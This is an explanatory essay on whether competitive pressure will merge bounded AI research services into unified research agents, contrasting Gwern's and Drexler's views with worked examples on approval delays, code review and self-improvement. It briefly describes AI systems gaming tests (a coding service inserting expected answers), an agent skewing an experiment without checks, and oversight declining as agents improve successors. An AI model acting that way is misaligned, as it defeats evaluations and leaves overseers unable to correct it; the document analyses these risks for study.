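# Competitive pressure to merge automated AI research services into unified agents

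## Tools, services and agents in AI research

AI systems do a growing part of AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering used to develop AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems increasingly help to build their own next versions. A company can automate AI R&D with many bounded services, each of which does one task and stops, or with an agent that carries out a whole project from the question to the result.

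Writers on AI disagree about whether competition will favor agents or more limited tools and services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that bounded services can automate AI research without a unified agent. The question is difficult partly because "merging" services into an agent can mean several different things, which one small project can illustrate.

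### One project, two ways of running it

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new optimiser improves a small language model. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The simplest one is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A new optimiser might replace $g_t$ with an average of recent gradients, in the hope that the model reaches the same error with less computation.

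Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, each with its own inputs and outputs. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The distinction between deciding and designing comes from researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, who separated high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments.

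When the project uses a set of services, the first reads recent papers and returns five candidate optimisers, with a rough cost for testing each. A researcher picks one and writes down the hypothesis that it should reach the old optimiser's final error in 20 per cent fewer steps. The designing service turns this into a plan for sixty runs, with three repetitions at each of ten learning rates for both optimisers. The researcher reads the plan and corrects it if the old optimiser has had less tuning than the new one. The building service writes and debugs the training code. The running service launches the runs, watches them and restarts any that fail. This stage can be trivial for a small model, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that large experiments also require researchers to spread the work efficiently over many machines. The analysing service checks whether the gap between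 the two optimisers is larger than the variation between repetitions, and the communicating service writes a memo. Between services, the researcher judges whether the output is good enough and chooses what to start next.

Research stages can be separated, at least in testing. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tests three of them as separate tasks. In one task, the system designs an experiment. It receives a structured idea $I = \{p, g, r, m\}$ (the research problem, the gap in existing work, the motivation and the proposed method) and returns a plan $P$. In another, it writes the paper from $I$, $P$ and the findings $F$. The testers supply the inputs separately for each task, so a poor idea at one stage cannot affect the next.

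*AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), warns that early errors in a research project can grow as they pass to later stages. It also describes research as a process with loops, in which a reviewer's objection can send a finished manuscript back for more experiments. Each loop adds another handoff for the researcher coordinating separate services.

If a single agent runs the whole project, it starts with a computing budget and the instruction to find out whether the new optimiser is better. The agent drafts a plan, writes the code and starts a short trial run. After two thousand steps the error rises sharply, so the agent reads the log, lowers the learning rate and restarts. It then finds that the new optimiser is better only at low learning rates, so it adds runs that were not in the plan, drops others that have become pointless, and writes the memo.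 It has gone back from running experiments to designing them twice without anyone's approval, which saved time. But if the agent retuned only the new optimiser after the error rose, the comparison is no longer fair, and nobody checked the work between stages to catch the mistake.

### What counts as a tool, a service or an agent

A tool AI returns information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. The distinction goes back to Holden Karnofsky, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. In his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter $P$, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. In the optimiser project, a program that recommends learning rates for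 the researcher to try is a tool.

In Drexler's sense of the term, an AI service delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. The forum LessWrong contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unbounded period. Unlike a tool, a running service launches and restarts jobs by itself, and its client may be another program.

An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what it observes. A unified research agent is a single agent that takes a research project through several stages and decides what to do next.

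A service can also be an agent. The building service is quite likely an agent internally, since it writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It is still a service because it delivers one specified thing and then stops. Drexler does not object to agents of this sort and counts them among the products that AI development can supply. The presence of agents in a laboratory therefore does not settle his disagreement with Gwern, which is about how broad a single agent's work is.

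A laboratory can score highly on an automation scale without merging its services. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 3 the AI does large chunks under close human direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. A laboratory could score 4 on every task with sixty-odd unconnected services. The scale begins to reflect unification only near the top. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 in Anthropic's use of the scale means a system that finds a problem, works out what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys the solution. Anthropic has not reached that level in any of the work it measured.

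### Five things that merging can mean

In the least demanding sense of "unified", one model does the work at every stage. A team can do this by sending the same model six separate requests, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A project can also be centralised without using the same model throughout. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which an "experiment progress manager" coordinates four stages: a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to find out what each contributes. The system uses several models, with OpenAI's o3 critiquing the code after it has run and a model that reads images commenting on the figures.

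An agent can use shared memory across experiments without choosing which research stage comes next. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a coding agent works through four experimental stages. Its prompt contains the research idea, which stays the same throughout, and a summary of the experiments so far in the current stage, including why any failed. With this summary, the agent need not repeat a run that has already crashed. The designers fixed the stages and wrote a prompt for each, so the memory affects only how the agent does each stage.

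When people speak of an autonomous researcher, most probably mean one with the authority to choose the next step. This authority is easy to confuse with the absence of a person. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that starts from nine suggested topics and receives no user input while it forms its ideas. Four specialised agents review the literature, discuss candidate directions and draft a proposal. If the proposal passes automated review, it is handed on in written form to the planning, experiment and writing stages. Kong and colleagues report that the system ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. No single agent ran a project from start to finish, even though no person managed the handoffs.

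Authority also comes in degrees, and people can delegate most decisions of one kind while keeping most of another. Anthropic used a classifier to sort the decisions in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. These figures depend on how the classifier separates planning from execution, and coding sessions are not whole research projects.

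Persistence across projects means keeping memory, plans or goals after a project ends. The agent that tested the optimiser may have had full control for a week, then ended once it delivered its memo, leaving a fresh copy to start the next project with no memory of the last. But knowledge can outlast the agents that gathered it, so a lasting record should be distinguished from a lasting goal. Drexler describes developers who pool data from many running copies of a system, feed it to a central development service, and then test and release an upgraded version. The upgrade draws on everything the copies encountered, though none of them had a plan that outlived its task.

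Finally, developers can train the whole system end to end on one objective instead of training each part on its own task. In the optimiser project, this might mean rewarding every step from the choice of idea to the memo according to whether the claimed improvement holds up on a larger model. A system can have memory without this training, as in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, where the memory is text in a prompt. End-to-end training also does not require a wide remit. Drexler holds that it is compatible with services, and his favourite example is machine translation. A translation system can learn from the quality of its final output and still only translate.

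An experiment can thus support one kind of merging without supporting the others. If a shared memory halved the number of wasted runs, that would be a reason to share memory, but not to let the agent choose its own projects or to keep it running between them.

### An orchestrator with subagents

Some current systems look like a unified agent as a whole, but their parts look like separate services. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An orchestrator agent assigns the work to subagents, which are temporary agents that each do one piece and report back. In the optimiser project, an orchestrator might give each of ten subagents one learning rate to test, compare their reports and then decide whether the idea deserves a larger trial. Much of the system's other behaviour depends on the harness, the software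 around a model that gives it tools, memory and rules for when to act and stop.

| Dimension | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|
| One model at every stage | Optional: one model can fill all the roles, or a cheaper one can do the subagents' work |
| Shared memory | Partial: the orchestrator holds the record of the project, while a subagent may see only its instructions |
| Authority to choose the next step | Yes for the orchestrator; a subagent chooses only within its own piece |
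| Persistence across projects | Only if the harness saves notes, plans or goals when the project ends |
| One objective trained end to end | Not needed: developers can assemble the system from existing models |

Drexler's scheme allows for an orchestrator that directs subagents, since he expects some services to coordinate others. Whether the orchestrator is itself a service depends on the bounds of its task. An orchestrator that must answer one question about one optimiser by Friday is a service, however many subagents it directs, but one with a standing instruction to improve the company's models is not, even if it runs on the same software.

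### Goals that have to survive a rewrite

The distinction matters because of a long-standing worry about machines that improve themselves. Suppose an agent pursues some goal and builds a more capable successor. If the successor's goal differs a little, the system no longer pursues the original goal and is harder to correct. Before each rewrite, the agent, or the people who rely on it, would want assurance that the goal will be preserved, and they would need that assurance about a system more capable than the one they have. Small risks also accumulate. If each rewrite preserved the goal with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that fifty rewrites would all preserve it would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61.

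In Drexler's picture, this problem hardly arises. The services that test the optimiser do not rewrite themselves. Developers use a better optimiser in the next training run, which produces a better model, and they use that model in the next generation of services. Each improvement contributes to the next, but no system improves itself, so none has to preserve its goals while rebuilding itself, and the goals belong to the clients who order the work.

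The problem returns if one agent decides what to research, keeps its aims from project to project and trains its own successor. The agent's authority over the next step and its lasting goals contribute most to the problem. Using the same model for every service matters less, but a flaw in that model's aims could appear in all of them at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a possible future stage in which Claude could continuously improve future versions of Claude. That description fits both a lasting agent with plans for its successor and a large number of bounded runs without such plans.

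Using AI services instead of agents does not guarantee safety. Drexler himself sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he calls for further study of how to prevent interacting services from collectively behaving like an agent.

### Three proposed sources of pressure

A company in a race may care more about results than about goal stability. If merged systems deliver results sooner or more cheaply, its rivals will feel obliged to merge theirs too. There are three proposed reasons why merged systems might be faster or cheaper.

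One competitive pressure to merge automated research services into unified agents is the need for speed. If a project has six stages that take an hour each, and a researcher needs a day at each of the five handoffs between them, the work takes six hours and the waiting takes five days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. Such delays create pressure to let software, rather than people, decide the next step.

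The difficulty of coordinating separate services also creates pressure to merge them, and it would remain even if no person were involved in passing work between them. Each service has to put its findings into a form that the next can use, and some information may be lost. For example, in a test of a new optimiser, the building service might reduce the numerical precision of the training code to fit it into memory. Without a record of that change, the analysing service might attribute the resulting errors to the optimiser. This favours shared memory, and perhaps a single agent with access to the whole history.

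The third reason to merge research services into one agent is the length of research projects. A test of one optimiser ends within days, but a programme to find a better training method may take a year and hundreds of experiments, many of which make sense only given earlier failures. Somebody or something has to remember why the team abandoned an idea and recognise, months later, that the reason no longer holds.

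## Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools

Gwern's essay answers a proposal that developers should build tools and leave the acting to people. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that worked on the dangers of highly capable AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained among other things that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.

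His proposal depends on separating working out the best action from carrying it out. In the passages that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, he observes that programmers can do this with almost any existing software. IBM's Watson gave spoken answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each instead. He thought a general AI that stopped at the list would have no reason to trick its users, since neither working out the options nor listing them is an instruction to maximise anything. He thought it could still be extremely useful, even for working out how to make AI safe, and that this should be the "default picture" of how general AI will work.

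*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later forum post, treats that last remark as a forecast and summarises an early reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute. Yudkowsky answered that a tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously the approach developers should or will take.

Gwern makes the stronger claims that agents will win customers because a system that waits for people is slow and expensive, and that agents will also be more intelligent than tools because choosing actions improves a system's inference and learning. He also disputes Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, Google Maps. Google presumably tests variations of it on users constantly and keeps whatever increases use, while drivers who follow its directions change the traffic that the next directions must take into account. Gwern thinks Google Maps has become an agent with a hidden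 goal, although its designers meant to build a tool.

### People as the slowest step

The economic argument starts from what customers want. A driver wants to reach a destination, and good directions are only a substitute for being driven there. Similarly, an AI developer wants a better model, and a ranked list of experiments has no value to it until somebody runs them.

Gwern connects this to speed through Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when one step gets faster:

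$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the time that the step takes, $s$ is the factor by which the step speeds up, and $S$ is the speed-up of the whole process. Removing the step makes $s$ infinite, so $S = 1/(1-p)$. Output then rises by about 11 per cent if the step took 10 per cent of the time, and doubles if it took half. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, no improvement to the trading algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast when a person accounts for half the delay in each decision.

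The share $p$ also changes as AI improves. Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours, including one hour of a person's work. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If better software then cuts the other nine hours to one, the person's hour becomes half the cycle, and removing it doubles the speed. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to remove people to grow until companies accept an agent that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

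People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favorable example for this argument because every game has a clear result, so players could find out they were doing more harm than good. A laboratory may not learn for months that a research conclusion was wrong, so it is much harder to tell when its researchers have stopped helping.

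Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He also expects customers to prefer agents only if the agents are not considerably worse.

### Agency within AI research

His second claim concerns AI research more directly, because many of the actions he has in mind are ones AI researchers take. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* sorts these actions by level, from choices within a single computation to experiments in the outside world.

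At the lowest level, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to attend to and how long to compute before it answers. During training, a system can choose its step size (the learning rate $\eta$ in the optimiser project) and which data to learn from. Gwern cites a known result that choosing data well can reduce the number of labelled examples needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

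A learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can need far fewer labels than one that receives examples at random. Suppose examples lie along a line, with one label to the left of an unknown point and another label to the right. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line. If it can choose, it gets the label of the middle example, discards the half that cannot contain the point and repeats. Ten labels are enough, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Real data seldom divide this neatly, so the example shows why choosing helps but does not predict how much it would help in practice.

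Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, come further up. A search program can try some settings, monitor the runs and use the results to pick the next ones. Gwern sees no difference in principle between choosing a learning rate and choosing the number of layers in a network, so he treats designing whole architectures as the same kind of search. He argues that people restrict automated search to a few settings only because a wider search has been too difficult.

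Planning experiments works in a similar way. The optimiser test had 60 runs, covering ten learning rates and two optimisers with three repetitions of each combination. Suppose that after one repetition of each combination, six of the learning rates have plainly failed for both optimisers. An adaptive planner can drop those six and repeat only the other four. It needs 20 runs in the first round and 16 more to finish the repetitions, which leaves 24 for the comparisons that are still close.

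Exploration matters most where good outcomes are rare. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and reached positions that were not in its human data. Gwern credits this second phase with raising it from professional to superhuman strength. A system that learns only from a fixed collection of past experiments could have similar gaps in its data, because researchers seldom try experiments that seem foolish to them.

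These examples support adaptive choice much more strongly than they support a unified research agent. "Action" in this argument covers everything from attention within a network to flying a drone. A program that picks the next learning rate and stops when its budget runs out is adaptive, but it is still a bounded service. Gwern himself imagines a service that takes a customer's data and measure of success and designs a suitable network, using what it learned from thousands of earlier customers' tasks. It would have memory across projects and considerable freedom in how it worked, but the customer would still set its goal.

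Gwern concedes that adaptive systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. He expects the gains to outweigh these drawbacks in the long run, as data sets grow and tasks become more valuable.

### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern backs the second claim with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. Where actions do not help, it can match the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. If $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of behaviours open to the tool, $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ the larger set open to the agent and $V(\pi)$ the value of a behaviour $\pi$, then

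$$\Pi_{\text{tool}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{agent}} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

The inequality is correct, since adding options cannot make the best one worse. But it compares the best behaviour available to each system, while a laboratory gets whatever behaviour its training produced. Gwern gives two conditions for closing that gap: the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and its work must continue long enough for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its drawbacks. In a laboratory, it also matters that the agent's mistakes do little harm and that supervising it takes little effort.

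Suppose an agent is allowed to stop training runs that look hopeless, and it stops ten. Nine would have failed, and stopping them saves 10 hours of computing each. The tenth would have succeeded, and repeating it takes 100 hours, so the agent saves 90 hours and loses 100. A tool that only flagged the same ten runs would have done better if a researcher had noticed the exception. The agent could learn to leave such runs alone, but it gets no data on how a stopped run would have ended. To get that data, it has to let some apparently hopeless runs continue, which uses more computing time.

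Supervising tools also takes time, and the supervision is sometimes only nominal. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A researcher who approves every flagged run without looking adds a delay and catches no errors. The proof therefore doesn't settle how often people catch errors that the agent would have made, or how serious those errors are.

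### Barak's reply about where the intelligence lies

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that developers will build them, and he does not think that people must always stay in the loop. But he disputes that intelligence comes from agency. He argues that training a model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. In his view, a very large predictive model provides most of the intelligence, and a light adapter makes it useful for a particular purpose. His example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, where he estimates that the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the training computation.

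If Barak is right, tools and agents can specialise instead of competing. A laboratory could build one predictive model and use it to recommend experiments in some settings and run them in others. The listed gains from agency would then be marginal improvements to a system that gets most of its ability from prediction.

The 99.9 per cent figure is for a model from 2022. The proportion has certainly changed since then, because developers have moved much more of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Training still starts with prediction.

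Barak's picture also supports Gwern's economic argument, because if nearly all the cost lies in the predictive model, a company that owns a good tool can turn it into an agent with only a cheap adapter. Gwern mentions that GPT-3, which learned purely by predicting text, could already imitate agents well. A rival that wants to save time by removing people can then make that change quickly, whether or not agency makes the model more intelligent.

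### Two research cycles

How much time a laboratory saves by removing people depends on how long the other steps in the cycle take. The figures below are illustrative and cover two cycles. In the first, an agent prepares a large training run, waits for a researcher to approve it and then starts it. In the second, the agent does the same with a short trial.

| | Large training run | Short trial |
|---|---|---|
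| Computation | 72 hours | 5 minutes |
| Agent's work | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Waiting for approval | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 75 hours | 40 minutes |
| Cycle without the wait | 73 hours | 10 minutes |
| Speed-up from removing the wait | about 3 per cent | fourfold |

Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of $75/73$, or about 1.03, for the large run, where $p = 2/75$, and a speed-up of 4 for the short trial, where $p = 30/40$. A laboratory working around the clock could complete 36 of the short cycles a day with approvals and 144 without them.

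Approval is more valuable for the large run than for the short trial. Suppose a researcher can spot any flaw that would ruin a run, and that fixing a flawed plan takes another hour of the agent's work and another approval. Without approval, a flawed plan wastes the whole first attempt, so the large run takes 146 hours instead of 78. Approval then saves time on average if more than about 3 per cent of plans are flawed. For the short trial, approval never saves time, since a failed attempt wastes only ten minutes. A laboratory that cares only about speed would therefore require approval only for its large runs.

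A researcher can also approve trials in batches, instead of approving each one separately or none at all. Twenty short trials take 800 minutes with separate approvals, 230 minutes with a single approval for the whole batch, and 200 minutes with no approvals. Batch approval therefore saves most of the time that removing approvals would save, and the agent still works within a fixed budget on a question that somebody else chose. This is one reason to take seriously Drexler's claim that oversight need not slow research.

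The calculation treats each project in isolation. While one experiment waits for approval, the computers can usually run another. The wait then delays the first project's answer without reducing the number of experiments the laboratory completes. Waiting does more harm when each experiment depends on the last, because no other useful run on that question is ready to start.

### Review and computation as bottlenecks in 2026

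Ordinary software development is a good example of the short cycle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally check before it is merged. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools.

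Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mainly by shifting review from people to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

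People did not get faster at reviewing. For pull requests that still received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, that threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because, as He and colleagues describe it, the company routed a growing share of the code around human review.

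The study found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and the fixes that followed AI-written changes gave no sign of more defects. These measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so any harm from the lighter review may not have appeared yet. The study also covers only one company, chosen for its unusually favourable conditions, and the work studied was not AI research. The pressure came from a management target, and nobody measured whether the company would have lost business by keeping its old reviews.

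*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same imbalance across organisations, with AI-assisted changes outpacing people's capacity to review them. It describes a dispute between those who see human review as the obstacle to the promised gains and those who want people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its limit, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

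Computation is another bottleneck in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the extent to which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The inputs they list that could hold progress back include human labour, data, computation for experiments, and computation for running the AI researchers. They cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

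The estimate gives a share of computing, not how long researchers or agents wait, so it does not establish that AI research resembles the 72-hour cycle. The 90 per cent could consist of a few enormous experiments, where approvals hardly matter, or of many small ones, where they matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows what the experimental computing consists of, and that attempts to estimate how well labour can replace it have been inconclusive.

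Their model also contains a version of Amdahl's law for research itself. Suppose a training method has two necessary parts with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and that their computing costs add, so that the overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If AI can improve only the second part, $A$ can approach $A_1$ but never exceed it. If the two parts start out equal, even perfecting the second only doubles overall efficiency. So AI that is good at some research tasks could produce a burst of progress that stops when the other tasks become the constraint.

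A rough calculation suggests how strong the whole feedback loop is at present. Cunningham and colleagues say that progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in people or computing, if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ that of research effort. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ how strongly AI capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1, and they put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. That means one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, would have to raise research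 productivity by about 15 per cent.

For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, and $\ln 4 / 16$ is about 0.09, or 9 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. They also think the value is rising, and they have little data for several parts of the calculation.

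A company that finishes its research 20 per cent sooner has a competitive advantage even if the gain never compounds into self-sustaining acceleration. When computing is scarce, that gain would come less from launching experiments faster and more from launching better ones. This lends some support to Gwern's argument about choosing data and planning experiments, even where his argument about people being slow is weak.

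### Removing the person and merging the services

None of this shows that one agent will replace separate services. The company that He and colleagues studied used AI tools to write code and separate review bots to check it. It removed people from many of the handoffs but kept the two jobs separate, as FARS did with the stages of its research. Conversely, a single agent could carry out a project from question to memo and still have to ask a researcher before each expensive run.

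Economic forecasts can blur the same distinction. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. From 2025 to 2045, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World. The model covers the whole economy, assumes that the agents are safe, and defines Tool World as limited by human population growth, so most of the gap follows from the set-up. A large number of bounded services that needed no human workers would belong in Agent World. The comparison estimates how much replacing people would raise growth and does not address how a laboratory should organise its software.

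The trivial proof also applies to merging, subject to the same conditions. A unified agent could imitate a set of services by calling each in turn, so its best possible behaviour is at least as good as theirs. But the agent has to learn when to depart from that sequence, and if it also takes over the checking between stages, it may repeat its own mistakes when it checks.

Gwern remarks that an algorithm can do more when it models and controls more of the layers between itself and its environment, which is a stronger reason to merge services. His example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The gain came from judging each choice by its consequences for later ones, not from removing a human,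 since no person had been approving each video.

Research decisions can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose one service chooses between two architectures and another then sets the learning rate. At a low learning rate, architecture A has an error of 3.0 and architecture B an error of 3.3. At a high rate, A has 3.2 and B has 2.8. If the first service tests both architectures at the low rate, it picks A, and the second service keeps the low rate and reports 3.0. Each service has done its own job correctly, but they miss the best combination, which is B at the high rate. A single search over both choices would find it in four runs. This is a reason to merge those two decisions, but it applies to other stages of a project only to the extent that their choices interact as strongly.

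## Drexler's case for automating AI research with bounded services

Gwern expects competition to turn tools into agents. Drexler begins with how laboratories already develop AI systems and asks what happens as software takes over more of that work. He calls the outcome comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The services are comprehensive because one of them develops new services, so a laboratory that lacks a service for a task can order one. Together they could then match the abilities of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to perform any intellectual task.

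Drexler uses the automation of AI R&D to challenge two reasons for the common belief that AGI agents are close to inevitable. The first is that self-improving AI would turn into such an agent, and the second is that such an agent would be too valuable to forgo.

### From divided work to recursive improvement

Some AI researchers look for general methods, such as architectures and training algorithms. Application developers pick from these, combine them with existing components, train the result for one purpose and revise it based on how it performs. Drexler expects this structure to survive automation, since any process that turns general principles into particular products requires similar steps. Automation can therefore advance task by task, with people still able to fill any role. Over time they would do less of the technical work and spend more effort describing what they want and judging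 the results.

Improvement becomes recursive because better AI services help build the next ones, without any service having to rewrite itself. Drexler compares this to today's research community, where loosely connected groups advance every part of the technology. As their work is automated, progress per unit of human effort could rise without any obvious limit.

The comparison is a good reason to think fast improvement does not require a unified agent, but a unified agent might still be faster. Research groups also duplicate each other's experiments and can take months to notice each other's results, and a laboratory in a race would care about those losses.

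Drexler writes that "Agents are products, not development tools." He argues that an agent would have to be good at developing AI before it could rewrite itself into something far more capable. Its developers would already know how to train and run such systems from their experience with weaker ones, and they would have plenty of development work waiting. They could apply the new system directly to that work and keep the advantages of separate components, which they can test and replace one at a time. Putting the same abilities inside one opaque, self-modifying system would give up those advantages for no gain that he can see.

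Drexler thinks customer demand gives developers little reason to build a unified agent. Customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and they care about quality, reliability and price, so no single service needs every ability. With separate services, a laboratory can also commission competing designs and have other systems check them for flaws.

Drexler thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless this is actively prevented, because many people want to and comprehensive AI services would make it easier. But he denies that economic or military competition creates a need for one.

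### How optimisation narrows a component

A service that can design AI systems might seem likely to develop aims of its own. Drexler thinks optimisation works against this, because developers select components that do a bounded task well at low cost. A simple version of such a criterion is to minimise

$$J = E + \lambda C$$

where $E$ is the component's error on its task, $C$ is the computation it uses and $\lambda$ is the weight that developers put on cost. Suppose two versions of the analysing service in the optimiser project make equally few errors, but one spends a tenth of its computation on matters unrelated to the experiment. The other version has the lower $J$, so developers keep it. Stronger optimisation leaves less room for unrelated planning. Optimised components, Drexler writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination."

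Drexler's more careful claim is that a component may do things its developers don't know about, but not things that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to its objective. Irrelevant behaviour that uses few resources can therefore survive. So can behaviour that raises the score while defeating the purpose of the test, as when a coding service passes by inserting the expected answer. This is because optimisation fits the component to the measure of success, even if that measure is bad.

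The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises another difficulty in his summary of Drexler's report. An agent may learn or plan while it is running, for instance by using an external memory. Developers can select for good planning habits during training without knowing which plans the agent will later make. For example, a research agent might read notes on fifty earlier experiments before choosing the next one.

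### Oversight outside the research loop

Drexler accepts that people can slow research down, but he thinks this depends on whether they participate in it, guide it or monitor it. A researcher who approves every training run participates in the research loop, which has to wait for each approval. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by checking whether a new optimiser helps the developers who use it. Monitoring means watching where information and computing resources go and what the delivered components can do, so that people can intervene. Research can continue while people guide and monitor it.

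Bounded services work best for automating basic research, because a better optimiser has no effect on the outside world until somebody uses it to train a system and deploys that system. Drexler therefore sees little need for people in the basic research loop. He expects more of the danger to come from applications, where the work already involves finding out what people want.

The separation is less clean when the research services are agents. A service that runs experiments may install software, use networked computers and spend money, so it can do damage before it delivers anything. A laboratory could isolate it, but an agent that cannot download software packages or read new papers will often work more slowly. Competition could therefore push laboratories to loosen the isolation, even if nobody objects to monitoring.

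Human participation can also save time, as approval did for the large training run in the earlier example. Drexler allows for this when he says that participation is optional and can be a contribution.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a workshop on automating AI R&D. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the workshop's expectation that, as AI does more of the research, "human oversight over AI R&D processes would likely decline". Drexler could accept that forecast if it meant only that people would approve fewer steps. But a decline in guidance or monitoring would be evidence against his claim that laboratories can keep both without losing speed.

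### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler agrees with Gwern that competition will transfer some decisions to machines. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, whoever waits for a person to decide may lose. He calls such decisions tactical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious criteria, so their quality matters more than their speed. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among.

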